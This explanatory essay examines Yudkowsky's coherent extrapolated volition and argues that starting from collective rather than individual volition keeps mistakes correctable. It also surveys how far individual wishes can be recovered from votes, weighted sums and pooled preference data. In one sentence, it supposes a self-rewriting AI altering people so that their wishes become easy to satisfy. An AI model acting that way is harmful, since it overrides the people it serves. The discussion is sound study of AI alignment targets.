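# Individual or collective volition: whether a choice to aggregate everyone's wishes can be undone, and what follows

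## What are individual and collective volition?

A person's volition is what they would want if they knew more and had more time to reflect, rather than what they decide now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, gave the word this meaning in 2004 while considering what a machine far more capable than any human should do, if someone could build one and make it work as intended. He proposed that it should begin by acting on the volition of humankind as a whole. An individual volition belongs to one person, while a collective volition is a single decision formed from the volitions of many people. Whether such a machine should start from individual or collective volition is mostly a question about ethics and group decisions, and people have debated it using Yudkowsky's terms.

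### Volition and decision

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains volition with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was.

A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky does not say which is best. He claims only that the helper cannot hand over box A and consider the matter closed because Fred asked for it. Fred would be disappointed and wish he had taken the other box. He wanted the diamond all along, and "box A" was his guess about where it was.

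Yudkowsky would permit very little of this between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because in his view people are bad at working out one another's volitions and too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. He thought an extremely powerful machine needed different precautions, since one that warned Fred his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted would be about as helpful as a bullet.

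The boxes are an easy case, since the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who does not. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what program Fred's volition would have an AI run. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Depending on how those years went, he might write quite different programs. Even so, the present Fred has wishes that bear on the answer. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

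Extrapolation means working out Fred's volition from the present Fred by supposing that he knew more, thought more, and had changed in ways he would endorse. A dynamic is the procedure that extrapolates his volition and turns the result into a decision. Even a bad procedure can be called a dynamic. Yudkowsky remarks that the name could apply to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

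### The 2004 formula

Yudkowsky summed up the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind in one sentence, which he called poetic, then explained each clause. Four of the clauses describe how a person's mind changes under extrapolation.

The first supposes that we "knew more", as in the case of the diamond, where we correct the person's mistaken belief and see what they then choose.

The second condition is that we "thought faster". For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking better as well as for longer.

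The third clause supposes that we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred decides to kill Steve, and tells himself that Steve harms others and somebody must stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. With less hatred in him he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Under this clause, the motives a person approves of therefore take priority over the ones that happen to be strongest.

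The fourth supposes that we "had grown up farther together". People change through company and argument, and Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. A dynamic therefore has to estimate how people would influence one another. Even a single person's volition is shaped by other people, but influencing Fred's volition is different from having a vote alongside his.

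The rest of the formula limits how the result may be used. The dynamic should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave matters open where they diverge. It should count only the desires a person would want counted, and the people whose volitions it extrapolates should be able to revise it. Yudkowsky's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the extrapolation of a single person more soberly: more true beliefs, more arguments considered, more self-knowledge, and some added self-control.

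### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far anyone should rely on an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolation scatters over several outcomes, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and no way of telling in advance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who has it. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, your present self would find the volition incomprehensible.

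Coherence is strong agreement among many volitions, with little muddle or spread on the point in question and no strong disagreement on the other side. It depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear preference held by 10%. He also wanted the dynamic to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our remote future selves turned out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a fair reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

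In Arbital's example, nearly everybody, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, while opinions on the best pizza topping might never converge. A machine following the collective volition should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

Human volitions may not cohere on much beyond such extremes. Yudkowsky accepted that humankind might not want anything in the required sense, in which case he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI intended to support human flourishing, treats his 2004 proposal as a precursor but does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

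### Initial and final dynamics

Whoever writes the first procedure will probably make mistakes, so Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an initial dynamic, a procedure that runs first and may replace itself with another. The final dynamic is whichever procedure is never replaced.

Programmers build a first dynamic, D₀, which extrapolates people's volitions, including which procedure they would want to come next. If the volitions favour another procedure, D₁, then D₁ takes over, extrapolates in its own improved way, and may give way to D₂. The process stops at a dynamic that people's volitions, as that dynamic extrapolates them, would keep. Yudkowsky called this renormalization. The programmers only need to make D₀ good enough to work out what should succeed it, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature or a constitution. If people's volitions opposed the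 whole project, the machine would shut itself down.

He allowed that different reasonable initial definitions of volition might settle into different final dynamics, each the best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as the result was a good place to live.

In a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky wrote that the relevant question was what extrapolated humankind would decide, and that what it would want was a special case of this. The machine he had in mind would make its own decisions, including decisions about its code, as an approximation to humankind's. A machine that can rewrite itself cannot treat human wishes merely as orders to fill. If its fixed goal were to satisfy people's wishes, it could meet that goal by altering people until their wishes were easy to satisfy.

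This line of thought superseded part of the essay before he published it. His first draft had confused a procedure for starting out with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and two days later he declared the text "already obsolete". The fault was in his rules about how much agreement each kind of action requires. Such rules produce compromises, and a requirement to compromise is a meta-rule, a rule about how rules are made. If people must compromise to abolish that requirement, they will hardly ever manage it. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic, and he moved the rules about agreement to the list of things people might choose later. He left the old passages in to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

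### Where the proposal came from

The essay, first titled "Collective Volition", gives Yudkowsky's views as of May 2004. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. The Foresight Institute (2004), a nanotechnology organisation, published his announcement that June. In it, he joked that if he heard no objections, he would assume the entire human species was content with the plan.

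He wrote it because he hoped to build such a machine and thought he owed people an account of what he would have it do. The proposals he had seen were short lists of moral principles for programmers to install, and none allowed for the list being wrong. He observed that moral opinion had changed within living memory, and that later generations might regard some ordinary practice of 2004 as people now regard slavery. Programmers also had no special claim to decide for everyone else. If the first dynamic gave nobody's volition extra weight, people would have less reason to fight over who got to write it. Philosophers call this general strategy indirect normativity, which means specifying a way to find out what is good instead of specifying the good itself.

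Yudkowsky later became much more doubtful that anyone could carry out the plan soon. In Arbital he describes it as a possible target for a project's second advanced AI. The first should do some limited task, because extrapolating everyone's volition is an open-ended mission, the goal refers to itself, and even "know more" is hard to define for a machine. In June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he called it "far out of reach for our first try at AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The web page *Aligned to whom?*, which accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still presents the proposal as their own attempt to answer the title's question, but calls the question a distraction from the more urgent task of halting development. These doubts are about whether anyone could build such an AI, and the ethical argument for starting with everyone does not depend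 on them.

### Three arrangements

People often use "individual volition" for two different plans without distinguishing them. One gives each person's volition its own territory, while the other gives a single person's volition power over everything. Baum (2020, *AI & Society*) distinguishes three choices facing anyone who wants a machine to follow a society's views: whose views have standing, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Both plans can measure volitions by extrapolation, but they differ in whose volitions have standing, how those volitions are combined, and whether they can change the rules.

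Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena inherit a farm with a stream and must decide whether to dam the stream near the top of the farm to make a pond. Ruth is for it. Omar is against it because he believes the water would flood the barn. Lena doesn't mind either way. If we extrapolated their wishes, Omar would learn that the barn stands well above the water and would mildly favour the pond. Lena would learn that the dam would dry out the orchard she loves at the lower end, and would strongly oppose it. Ruth, knowing all this, would still slightly prefer the pond.

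Under a single-person dynamic, one person's extrapolated volition decides the matter. Ruth's would probably lead to a dam, while Lena's would rule it out. The other two people count only if the chosen person's volition includes them. Ruth, for example, might conclude on reflection that she should not settle the question alone, and her volition would then bring in the other two. A small group can also take the place of the one person. Arbital discusses a version that extrapolates only the people who contributed to building the machine and relies on them to include everybody else if that is right.

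Before an individual dynamic can start, a surveyor must divide the farm into three plots, one for each heir, and set a rule for water that crosses a boundary. Each heir's volition then governs that heir's plot. If the rule lets owners do as they like with water on their own land, Ruth's volition leads to a dam on the upper plot and Lena's orchard dries out. If the rule forbids any change to the flow, there is no dam, even if all three heirs come to want one. Either way, the surveyor's rule settles the shared decision, and the heirs' volitions cannot change that rule.

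A collective dynamic forms one decision from all three volitions. Two heirs mildly want the pond and one strongly objects, so on Yudkowsky's account of coherence the dynamic would probably reject the dam, although all three might accept a smaller pond that spared the orchard. The people whose volitions count are called the extrapolation base. In the 2004 proposal, this was all human beings then alive, and others, such as chimpanzees, might be admitted in a later round. The three heirs can also revise the procedure itself. They might decide that in future a single objection should block any change to the stream, or that they would all be happier with separate plots and a fixed rule about water. The second decision would turn the collective dynamic into an individual one, a step Yudkowsky called a "one-way hatch" because he saw no way back.

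## Why is the step from collective to individual said to be irreversible?

Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own plan, which was that a machine following an extrapolated majority might oppress people, so it might be better to start with individual volition and give everyone their own wish. On this argument, people could still follow the majority if their own extrapolated volition chose to, so the individual start seems more generous.

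He replied that an individual dynamic would make sense as a final dynamic but could not serve as an initial one. People who began with a collective dynamic could move to an individual one, but those who began with an individual dynamic would have to stay in it, even if they would have been happier elsewhere.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky made the argument in a few lines of the 2004 essay and returned to it in an exchange with Christian Rovner, a reader who was uneasy about the power of majorities. Taken together, the two passages contain five steps:

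1. The programmers may be wrong about which arrangement is best, and about the details of whichever one they choose.
2. A collective dynamic can rewrite all its own rules, including its meta-rules, so it can turn itself into an individual dynamic.
3. In an individual dynamic, each volition governs its own domain and nothing else. No volition has a say over the rules that mark out the domains and settle how they affect one another.
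4. People's volitions can therefore correct a mistake in the rules of a collective dynamic, while a mistake in the rules of an individual dynamic is permanent.
5. Someone who does not know which arrangement is right should avoid starting with the one that makes mistakes permanent.

The programmers should therefore start with a collective dynamic.

The argument is that people can move from a collective dynamic to an individual one but cannot move back. It leaves open whether a collective would ever take that step.

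Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena, who inherited the farm, begin with one shared decision about the stream and later conclude that separate plots would suit them better. Through that shared decision, they can call in the surveyor and tell him what water rule to set. Now suppose the surveyor came first, and his rule allows the dam that dries out Lena's orchard. All three heirs, including Ruth, might come to regret the rule, but each heir's volition would still govern only one plot. They could make promises to each other about how to use their plots, but the surveyor's rule would remain in force.

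Yudkowsky wanted to avoid what he called "Singularity Regret", the prospect of humankind spending eternity wishing that the programmers had done something else. An individual dynamic would risk this as much as a fixed list of moral principles would, because the programmers would need to get its meta-rules "absolutely right, until the end of time, on the very first try".

### What kind of claim each step is

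Few people would dispute the prediction that programmers will make mistakes. Yudkowsky thought that even he would get at least one answer wrong if he guessed how extrapolated humankind would settle ten hard moral questions.

The claim that separate volitions cannot revise the rules separating them follows from what an individual dynamic is. Suppose the programmers tried to avoid the problem by adding an amendment clause, under which boundaries move whenever nine-tenths of all volitions favour the change. People could then escape a bad rule, but the clause would combine everybody's volitions into one decision, and it would need a settled answer to who "everybody" is. An arrangement with such a clause is a collective dynamic that leaves people a great deal of private space. The claim therefore holds, but only for individual dynamics that nobody can amend. Someone who wants both strong private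 domains and an amendment clause can accept it.

Rovner ran into the same difficulty when he wanted to give a minority that believed in some inalienable right power over only its own members. Yudkowsky answered that this was "a structurally determined individual dynamic". Even governing only oneself requires a rule about where one person's affairs stop, and that rule binds everyone else too.

The claim that a collective dynamic can rewrite its meta-rules is partly conceptual and partly a prediction. The design itself permits change. Yudkowsky told the mailing list in June 2004 that extrapolated humankind "may choose to change its dynamic", or may choose to write something other than an AI. But the members of a collective may never agree on the changes its procedure permits. A rule that required very wide agreement could keep the programmers' first attempt in force indefinitely, so he wanted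 a sufficiently strong win to be able to overturn everything.

Members might also fail to agree on anything. Bill Hibbard, who had his own proposal for basing an AI's values on human happiness, doubted that a collective volition would converge. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) points out that any prediction of what people would want is a spread of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Without one, the collective could not vote to switch to an individual dynamic, because it could not decide anything. In Yudkowsky's plan the machine would then stop without doing harm, so nobody would be trapped inside a collective, but nobody would have an individual dynamic either. Hibbard also observed that nothing would prevent somebody else from building a powerful machine by another method.

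Hibbard also disliked a "final" state of the human future, because history has so far always left room for further progress. He meant this as a criticism of the collective plan, but it applies more strongly to the individual one, because fixed boundaries between domains would remain whatever people came to want, while a collective dynamic would last only as long as people's volitions would keep it.

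The last step, about caution, is a moral claim. A person could accept all the other steps and still reject it, for instance by holding that nobody may put people under a majority's power, even briefly and with a good chance of release. How much caution should count also depends on what must be given up to keep a way out.

### Who counts as an individual

Yudkowsky supported the argument with two cases, one of them about chimpanzees. Any dynamic must start with a list of whose volitions to extrapolate, and under his plan the people on that list may add chimpanzees in the next round.

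An individual dynamic has no such next round, so the programmers would have to decide at the outset whether a chimpanzee gets a domain. If they wrongly left chimpanzees out, a sympathetic person could treat chimpanzees well within his or her own domain, but nobody could give them one of their own. If they wrongly included a creature or machine with no real volition, it would keep its share permanently. They would also have to specify what happens when a new individual comes into existence, and whose domain shrinks as a result.

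The case supports the argument well because it does not depend on any view about chimpanzees. Respecting individuals' wishes cannot settle who counts as an individual, because that question has to be answered first. People who care a great deal about individual rights disagree about the answer.

It also exposes a weakness in the collective start, which is that chimpanzees have no say in what humans decide about them. If chimpanzees ought to have counted from the beginning, only the beings already on the list can correct the programmers' mistake. That is better than a mistake nobody can correct, but what happens to the chimpanzees still depends entirely on whether extrapolated human volitions would care about them.

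### What an infant would want alone

The other case is a six-month-old baby. Extrapolation begins from the mind a person has now, and the baby has no notion of growing into an adult human. Yudkowsky remarks that this outcome is set only by human parents and genes, not by anything in the baby's own psychology. If a machine extrapolated the baby's mind alone, supposing it knew more and thought faster, the result might be an immensely capable infant that never became a person in the ordinary sense. He raised the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. Extrapolated strictly from their current minds, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue.

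An individual dynamic would give the parents' wishes no weight unless the baby's own extrapolated volition did. He thought steering infants away from becoming human in this way was like following philosophy off a cliff.

One reply is that his formula already deals with the problem. Extrapolation is supposed to work out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and a baby who grows up among other people becomes an adult. But nothing in the baby's mind specifies that its extrapolation should include an ordinary human upbringing, so adults would have to decide that when they define extrapolation.

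Another reply is that the programmers could add guardians, so that parents decide for a child until the age of eighteen. This would probably avoid the worst results, but it would add more meta-rules about the cutoff age, who qualifies as a guardian, and whether a person with dementia should have one again. An individual dynamic would make all of these rules permanent.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know the right answer about infants. A civilisation many centuries from now might say that far stranger minds than super-infants exist and that nobody has the right to judge them. Or humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to be next. He thought it was a separate question whether an adult could then choose to go back to being six. A collective dynamic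 could arrive at any of these answers, but an individual dynamic has one of them built in.

This matters more to the argument than his horror at the super-infant does. A reader who feels no horror and thinks the baby's volition should be left alone can still agree that the programmers should not settle the matter by accident. He conceded that future people might call him a bastard for exposing infants to the will of a majority, but wrote that the majority would then correct his folly "with no harm done".

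Whether that is true depends on timing. If the volitions rewrite the rules before the machine does anything to anyone, a bad first rule does no harm. If the correction comes later, some infants will already have lived under the wrong rule. Michael Wilson, another member of the mailing list, understood the plan roughly in the first way. In a November 2005 reply to a critic of the plan, he described it as close to a design in which the machine has to work out its goals before it starts to affect the world.

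A collective start does not guarantee that infants grow up, either. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine being the Last Judge, who sees the predicted outcome before the machine starts and can answer only yes or no. The judge sees weeping parents who have lost their children to some such arrangement, along with wise-sounding justifications for it from moral philosophy. Yudkowsky asked whether the judge should shut the machine down. He did not expect the situation to arise, but admitted that his confidence was exactly proportional to how much he wanted to avoid it.

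### If the hatch opened the other way

Rovner eventually described himself as a libertarian, by which he meant someone who does not impose his volition on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Building an individual dynamic would impose it by choosing libertarianism on everyone's behalf.

He said he would instead advocate starting with an individual dynamic if people could go from it to a collective one but not back. His case for starting with the collective therefore depends on which step can be undone, not on a belief that majorities deserve to rule. If people could move freely in both directions, the starting point would hardly matter. If neither dynamic could become the other, the programmers could not choose between them on grounds of caution and would have to choose on the merits.

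He had some sympathy for Rovner's position because he had once held a stricter version, which ruled out affecting a person even slightly without consent. He later came to think that people affect one another without consent throughout ordinary life, and that much of what is humane would be lost if that stopped. By 2004 he was unsure, and he presented starting with the collective as what an unsure person should do.

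Yudkowsky also conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows coercion, even taking the one-way hatch into account. Defenders of the argument tend to leave this concession out. Yudkowsky did not explain why the hatch would not justify the design, but a libertarian objects to the coercion itself. A collective that overrules someone this year has still coerced them, even if it sets them free next year. Moral caution might excuse the programmers, given what they knew, without making their choice right.

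The concession may go further than he intended. He imagined discovering later that he belonged to the 5% of humanity whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his "one chance to free humanity". His response was "the hell with it", because this was better than being dead. But if it was his one chance, the collective start was irreversible for him too. The collective as a whole can reverse it, but a member who wants to leave alone has to wait until enough of the others agree.

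### Whether a collective start takes one-way steps of its own

In the late correction to the essay, Yudkowsky gave a general rule: "Initial dynamics should not start out having already taken one-way steps." He wrote it about the requirement to compromise. He had a similar reason for leaving out rules meant to make the resulting world pleasant to live in, since they would be harder to remove once built in than to add later. An individual dynamic plainly breaks the general rule, but it is less obvious whether a collective one follows it.

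Starting any such machine is itself irreversible. Yudkowsky held that before that point the programmers may refuse to go on or switch the machine off, but may not steer it towards results they like. He expected that after it they would have no special role and no way to call the machine back. The same is true of the individual plan, so this gives no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

Choosing whose volitions to extrapolate, and how, is more troublesome. He granted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also thought that different starting points might lead to different final dynamics. If they do, the programmers' choice has effects that no later vote can undo, because the voters are already using the procedure the programmers gave them.

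A collective can also make changes that some of its members cannot undo. Yudkowsky considered the case where 80% of humanity formed one coherent block and voted to rewrite the dynamic to exclude everyone else. The remaining 20% would then have no vote on whether to be let back in. He called this a real possibility and declined to write in any rights that would rule it out. Starting with the collective leaves the rules open to change at first, but the design does not guarantee that everyone included at the start will keep a say in changing them.

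Some of his early critics on SL4, a mailing list where he and others discussed plans for advanced AI, wanted a guaranteed exit for that reason. In November 2005 Russell Wallace wrote that he would have far fewer problems with the plan if it included an escape clause, a right for people to reject the path the others were following and take a different one.

Wilson replied that this sounded like Wallace's own proposal, domain protection, with everyone starting in the same domain. He thought it was generally a bad idea for designers to make unchangeable pronouncements for the rest of history, and he counted domain protection as an example. He added that if an escape clause were a good idea, the collective volition would in theory put one in by itself.

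That is the one-way hatch argument applied to a single clause, and Wilson immediately said he did not fully trust it, because he thought the outcome would in practice depend on the initial conditions and structure of the process far more than Yudkowsky might like. This doubt is serious because a collective dynamic can repair a missing exit only if the people whose volitions it extrapolates would, in that extrapolation, notice that the exit is missing, and a badly built dynamic might get precisely that wrong. Wilson preferred adjusting the structure to make some conclusions easier to reach over writing rules directly. A programmer who did this would influence the result less openly than Wallace, who at least proposed a clause that everyone could read.

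A few months earlier, in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) had supposed that extrapolated minds settle into a small number of stable outcomes instead of one, and that the same person might reach different ones depending on their surroundings. He was uncomfortable with simply choosing the outcome that most people would reach. One alternative was for the Last Judge to divide the universe into parts, one for each outcome, with resources in proportion to how likely a random mind was to end up there. But he recognised that perhaps nobody in any of the outcomes would favour this division, or only those in the judge's own outcome would, and that outcome might have a weight of 3.2%. Dividing the universe among a few groups instead of billions of individuals requires fewer boundaries, but someone outside the groups still has to draw them.

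Goertzel's other suggestion would put off the one-way step. Humankind would build a machine to extrapolate its collective volition, then study the results. A second machine would extrapolate humankind's volition as changed by that study, and so on, until the results changed little from one machine to the next. Goertzel offered the scheme mainly for amusement, but he liked that living people would help decide their own future. As long as the machines only produce reports, nobody has taken the one-way step, and people can ignore a report they distrust. The drawback is that reading a forecast of your own considered opinions is likely to change them. Yudkowsky had already argued that seeing the reasoning of their extrapolated volition would hurt people, because they ought to invent their philosophies for themselves.

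## Can individual wishes be recovered from a collective preference?

A collective dynamic that rewrote its rules to become an individual one would also need information about each person's volition. A collective decision usually does not reveal this, because many different sets of individual wishes lead to the same result. The information needed to hand decisions back to individuals might therefore be missing.

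### Majority rankings

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena must also decide what to do with the barn. They can repair it, rent it out or demolish it, and they settle each pair of options by majority vote. Here are two sets of wishes they might have, with each heir's favourite first:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | repair, rent, demolish | repair, rent, demolish |
| Omar | rent, repair, demolish | repair, rent, demolish |
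| Lena | demolish, repair, rent | demolish, rent, repair |

In both cases, repairing beats renting, repairing beats demolishing, and renting beats demolishing, each by two votes to one. The collective ranking and the vote counts are therefore the same. But if the heirs later gave the barn to Omar, his volition would be to rent it out in the first case and repair it in the second. The example adds a third voter to a pair of rankings from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a paper about what computers can learn from people's choices.

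Three people can rank three options in 216 ways. Any given majority ranking results from 34 of these. Another 12 produce no majority ranking because the majority preferences form a cycle. For example, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

When everyone agrees, however, individual wishes can be recovered from the vote counts. If all three heirs prefer repairing to renting and renting to demolishing, every vote is three to nil, and we can infer each heir's ranking from the counts. So individual wishes are easiest to recover where people agree, but there switching to an individual dynamic would change little. The switch would matter to people where they differ, which is also where the information about their individual wishes is lost.

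### Weighted sums

A vote ignores how strongly people want things. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for combining people's wishes as a weighted sum, which does take strength into account:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here x is an option, u₁(x) measures how much the first person wants it, w₁ is the weight given to that person, and W(x) is the collective's total.

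Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, derive a similar formula from one requirement. If two separate groups both prefer one option to another, the combined group must prefer it too, and if one group strictly prefers it and the other has no objection, the combined group must strictly prefer it. Under some technical conditions, only a weighted average of individual preferences meets this requirement, and each person's weight stays the same whichever group they join.

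The sum contains more information than a vote, but it does not determine the individual scores. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a weight of 1. If both score repairing at 3, renting at 2 and demolishing at 1, the totals are 6, 4 and 2. If Ruth's scores are 6, 1 and 0 and Omar's are 0, 3 and 2, the totals are the same. Repairing is Omar's favourite option in the first case and his least favourite in the second.

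Anyone can produce more such pairs by raising Ruth's score for an option and lowering Omar's by the same amount. With three heirs and three options, there are nine unknown scores and only three totals. Each extra person adds three unknowns and no new total, so we can learn almost nothing about any one person from a sum over billions.

Some people's wishes may be impossible to recover because they have no effect on the collective preference. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that if the requirement about strict preferences is dropped, the rule may also sort people into ranks and average the preferences of only those in the highest rank present. Someone in a lower rank could then want anything without changing the result.

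### Knowing who has a stake

Economists face the same problem with households, since they can see what a family buys but not what each member wanted. In 2009, Pierre-André Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland looked for conditions under which a group's behaviour identifies its members' preferences.

Individual wishes are easier to recover if we know that some people have no stake in part of a decision. Suppose only Lena cares whether somebody prunes the orchard. If two plans for the farm differ only in the pruning, any difference between their totals must come from her wishes. If pruning raises the total by 4, Lena wants it. The 4 might reflect a strong wish with a small weight or a weaker wish with a larger one, but an individual dynamic would not need that distinction, because on her own plot Lena's wishes do not compete with anyone else's.

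The totals cannot show that Ruth and Omar are indifferent to pruning, so somebody has to know that already. The method also fails for anything that two or more people care about, such as the stream.

### Learning from pooled comparisons

Companies that train chatbots face this problem when they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, pool the replies without names, and fit a single score to each answer. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

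They illustrate the result with an imaginary chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal.

Counting the replies differently would not solve this. The same paper describes two populations in which everyone scores option A at 0. In the first, half the people score option B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half score B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Because half of each population picks B, anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. The pooled data therefore cannot reliably reveal even the average wish, let alone Omar's.

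Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer in different ways. They tested this on a set of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without including labels for which were which in the model's data. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method can therefore detect that a pool contains different standards, but it does not show which person held which standard. It also requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed, for example that they follow a bell curve.

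Later papers have made the limits more exact. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator of a broad standard type can reliably recover how much preferences vary between people without information about who gave which reply. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues on groups with systematically different preferences. Two-way comparisons can make such groups impossible to separate, which is a reason to ask for richer replies, such as a choice among three options.

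Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which extra replies would help. Suppose people split evenly between two options. Half may firmly want one option and half the other. Everyone may instead be wavering, and might answer differently tomorrow. Or nobody may have a preference, and they all pick at random because the form requires an answer. Anonymous two-way replies look identical in all three situations.

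Asking the same people again identifies the firm split. In that case, two different people disagree half the time but everyone repeats their own earlier answer, whereas waverers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Letting people reply "no preference" separates the indifferent from the waverers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it takes both kinds of extra data to recover all three quantities they study: which way the group leans, how much lasting disagreement it contains, and how many people have no preference. They tested this only on artificial data built to fit their assumptions. One assumption is that a second answer depends only on the person's preferences and chance, but a real person might remember the first answer and repeat it.

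Repeated comparisons can also reveal how strongly people feel, if those with stronger preferences answer more consistently. Gölz and colleagues showed in 2025 that one comparison per person cannot recover average strength of preference, however many people take part. Building on this, Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that each halving of the smallest gap between two averages adds only a roughly fixed number to the repeats needed. But they assume a known relation between strength and consistency, which would not hold for someone with a slight but perfectly steady preference. Existing data also contain few comparisons per person. LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

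Even where these methods succeed, most of what they recover describes the group. Someone who knew exactly how much lasting disagreement there was about barns would still need to know which answers were Omar's to decide what to do with his barn.

### When only the population is predictable

A collective dynamic might never have worked out anyone's individual volition. Yudkowsky's ideal was a detailed model of every mind, but he expected the machine only to approximate what such models would show, and its target was the volition of a population. He thought that might be enough for what he called emergency first aid, a limited set of measures on which people's volitions mostly agree.

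One of his reasons was that a simulation of a person might become so detailed that it was itself a person, and an ethical rule against creating such simulations could limit how accurately a machine predicts any individual. The machine might still be able to predict the population. He imagined one that was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would, on perfect extrapolation, agree with some proposition. That might be enough to write the next dynamic, even if the machine could not identify who would agree.

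For example, suppose each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of everyone else. With about 2,700 people, the share who agree will fall between 78% and 82% about 99 times in 100. But a guess that any particular person agrees will be wrong one time in five, no matter how many people are included.

The independence of people's opinions matters because, if a single argument would sway either everybody or nobody, the population is as hard to predict as one person. The right forecast might then be an 80% chance that all agree and a 20% chance that none do. In Yudkowsky's plan the extrapolated people influence one another, so their opinions are unlikely to be independent.

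Yudkowsky left open whether the extrapolation would contain anything recognisable as individual volitions voting. He would have liked to know that his own choices had counted, but he guessed that the plan did not require it.

This gives the collective start an advantage missing from the one-way hatch argument. A collective dynamic could begin with knowledge of the population, whereas an individual dynamic cannot govern Ruth's plot until it can extrapolate Ruth. But starting with only population-level knowledge also makes the hatch harder to use. A collective dynamic that had only ever estimated percentages would have no individual volitions to act on when it decided to change. It would have to extrapolate people one at a time, and if the rule against simulating persons was what had prevented this, more computing power might not help.

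### What a collective would have to keep

The people whose wishes a collective combined usually still exist, so it doesn't have to work backwards from its results to recover those wishes. After the vote on the barn, someone can ask Omar what he wanted. To act on each person's volition later, a collective needs access to each person's mind, a way to tell whose mind it is, and a method of extrapolation accurate enough for one person.

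A stored list of everyone's earlier volitions would be a poor substitute. It would cover only the questions the collective had already considered, so it might not help if Omar later had to decide whether to dig a well. It would also become outdated as he changed.

After years of living under collective decisions, Omar may want things he would not otherwise have wanted. If he would have endorsed these changes, his present mind is a fair place to start. If he would have rejected them, his earlier mind is the better starting point, but the machine can use it only if it kept a detailed record from before the changes. It would also need a record of anyone who dies before the switch. A collective that wants to keep the individual option fully open should therefore make such records early, although people may reasonably object to a machine that stores their minds.

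A collective could avoid all this by letting living people decide for themselves, which would need no records or extrapolation. But people would then get their decisions rather than their volitions, so Fred would get the empty box he chose.

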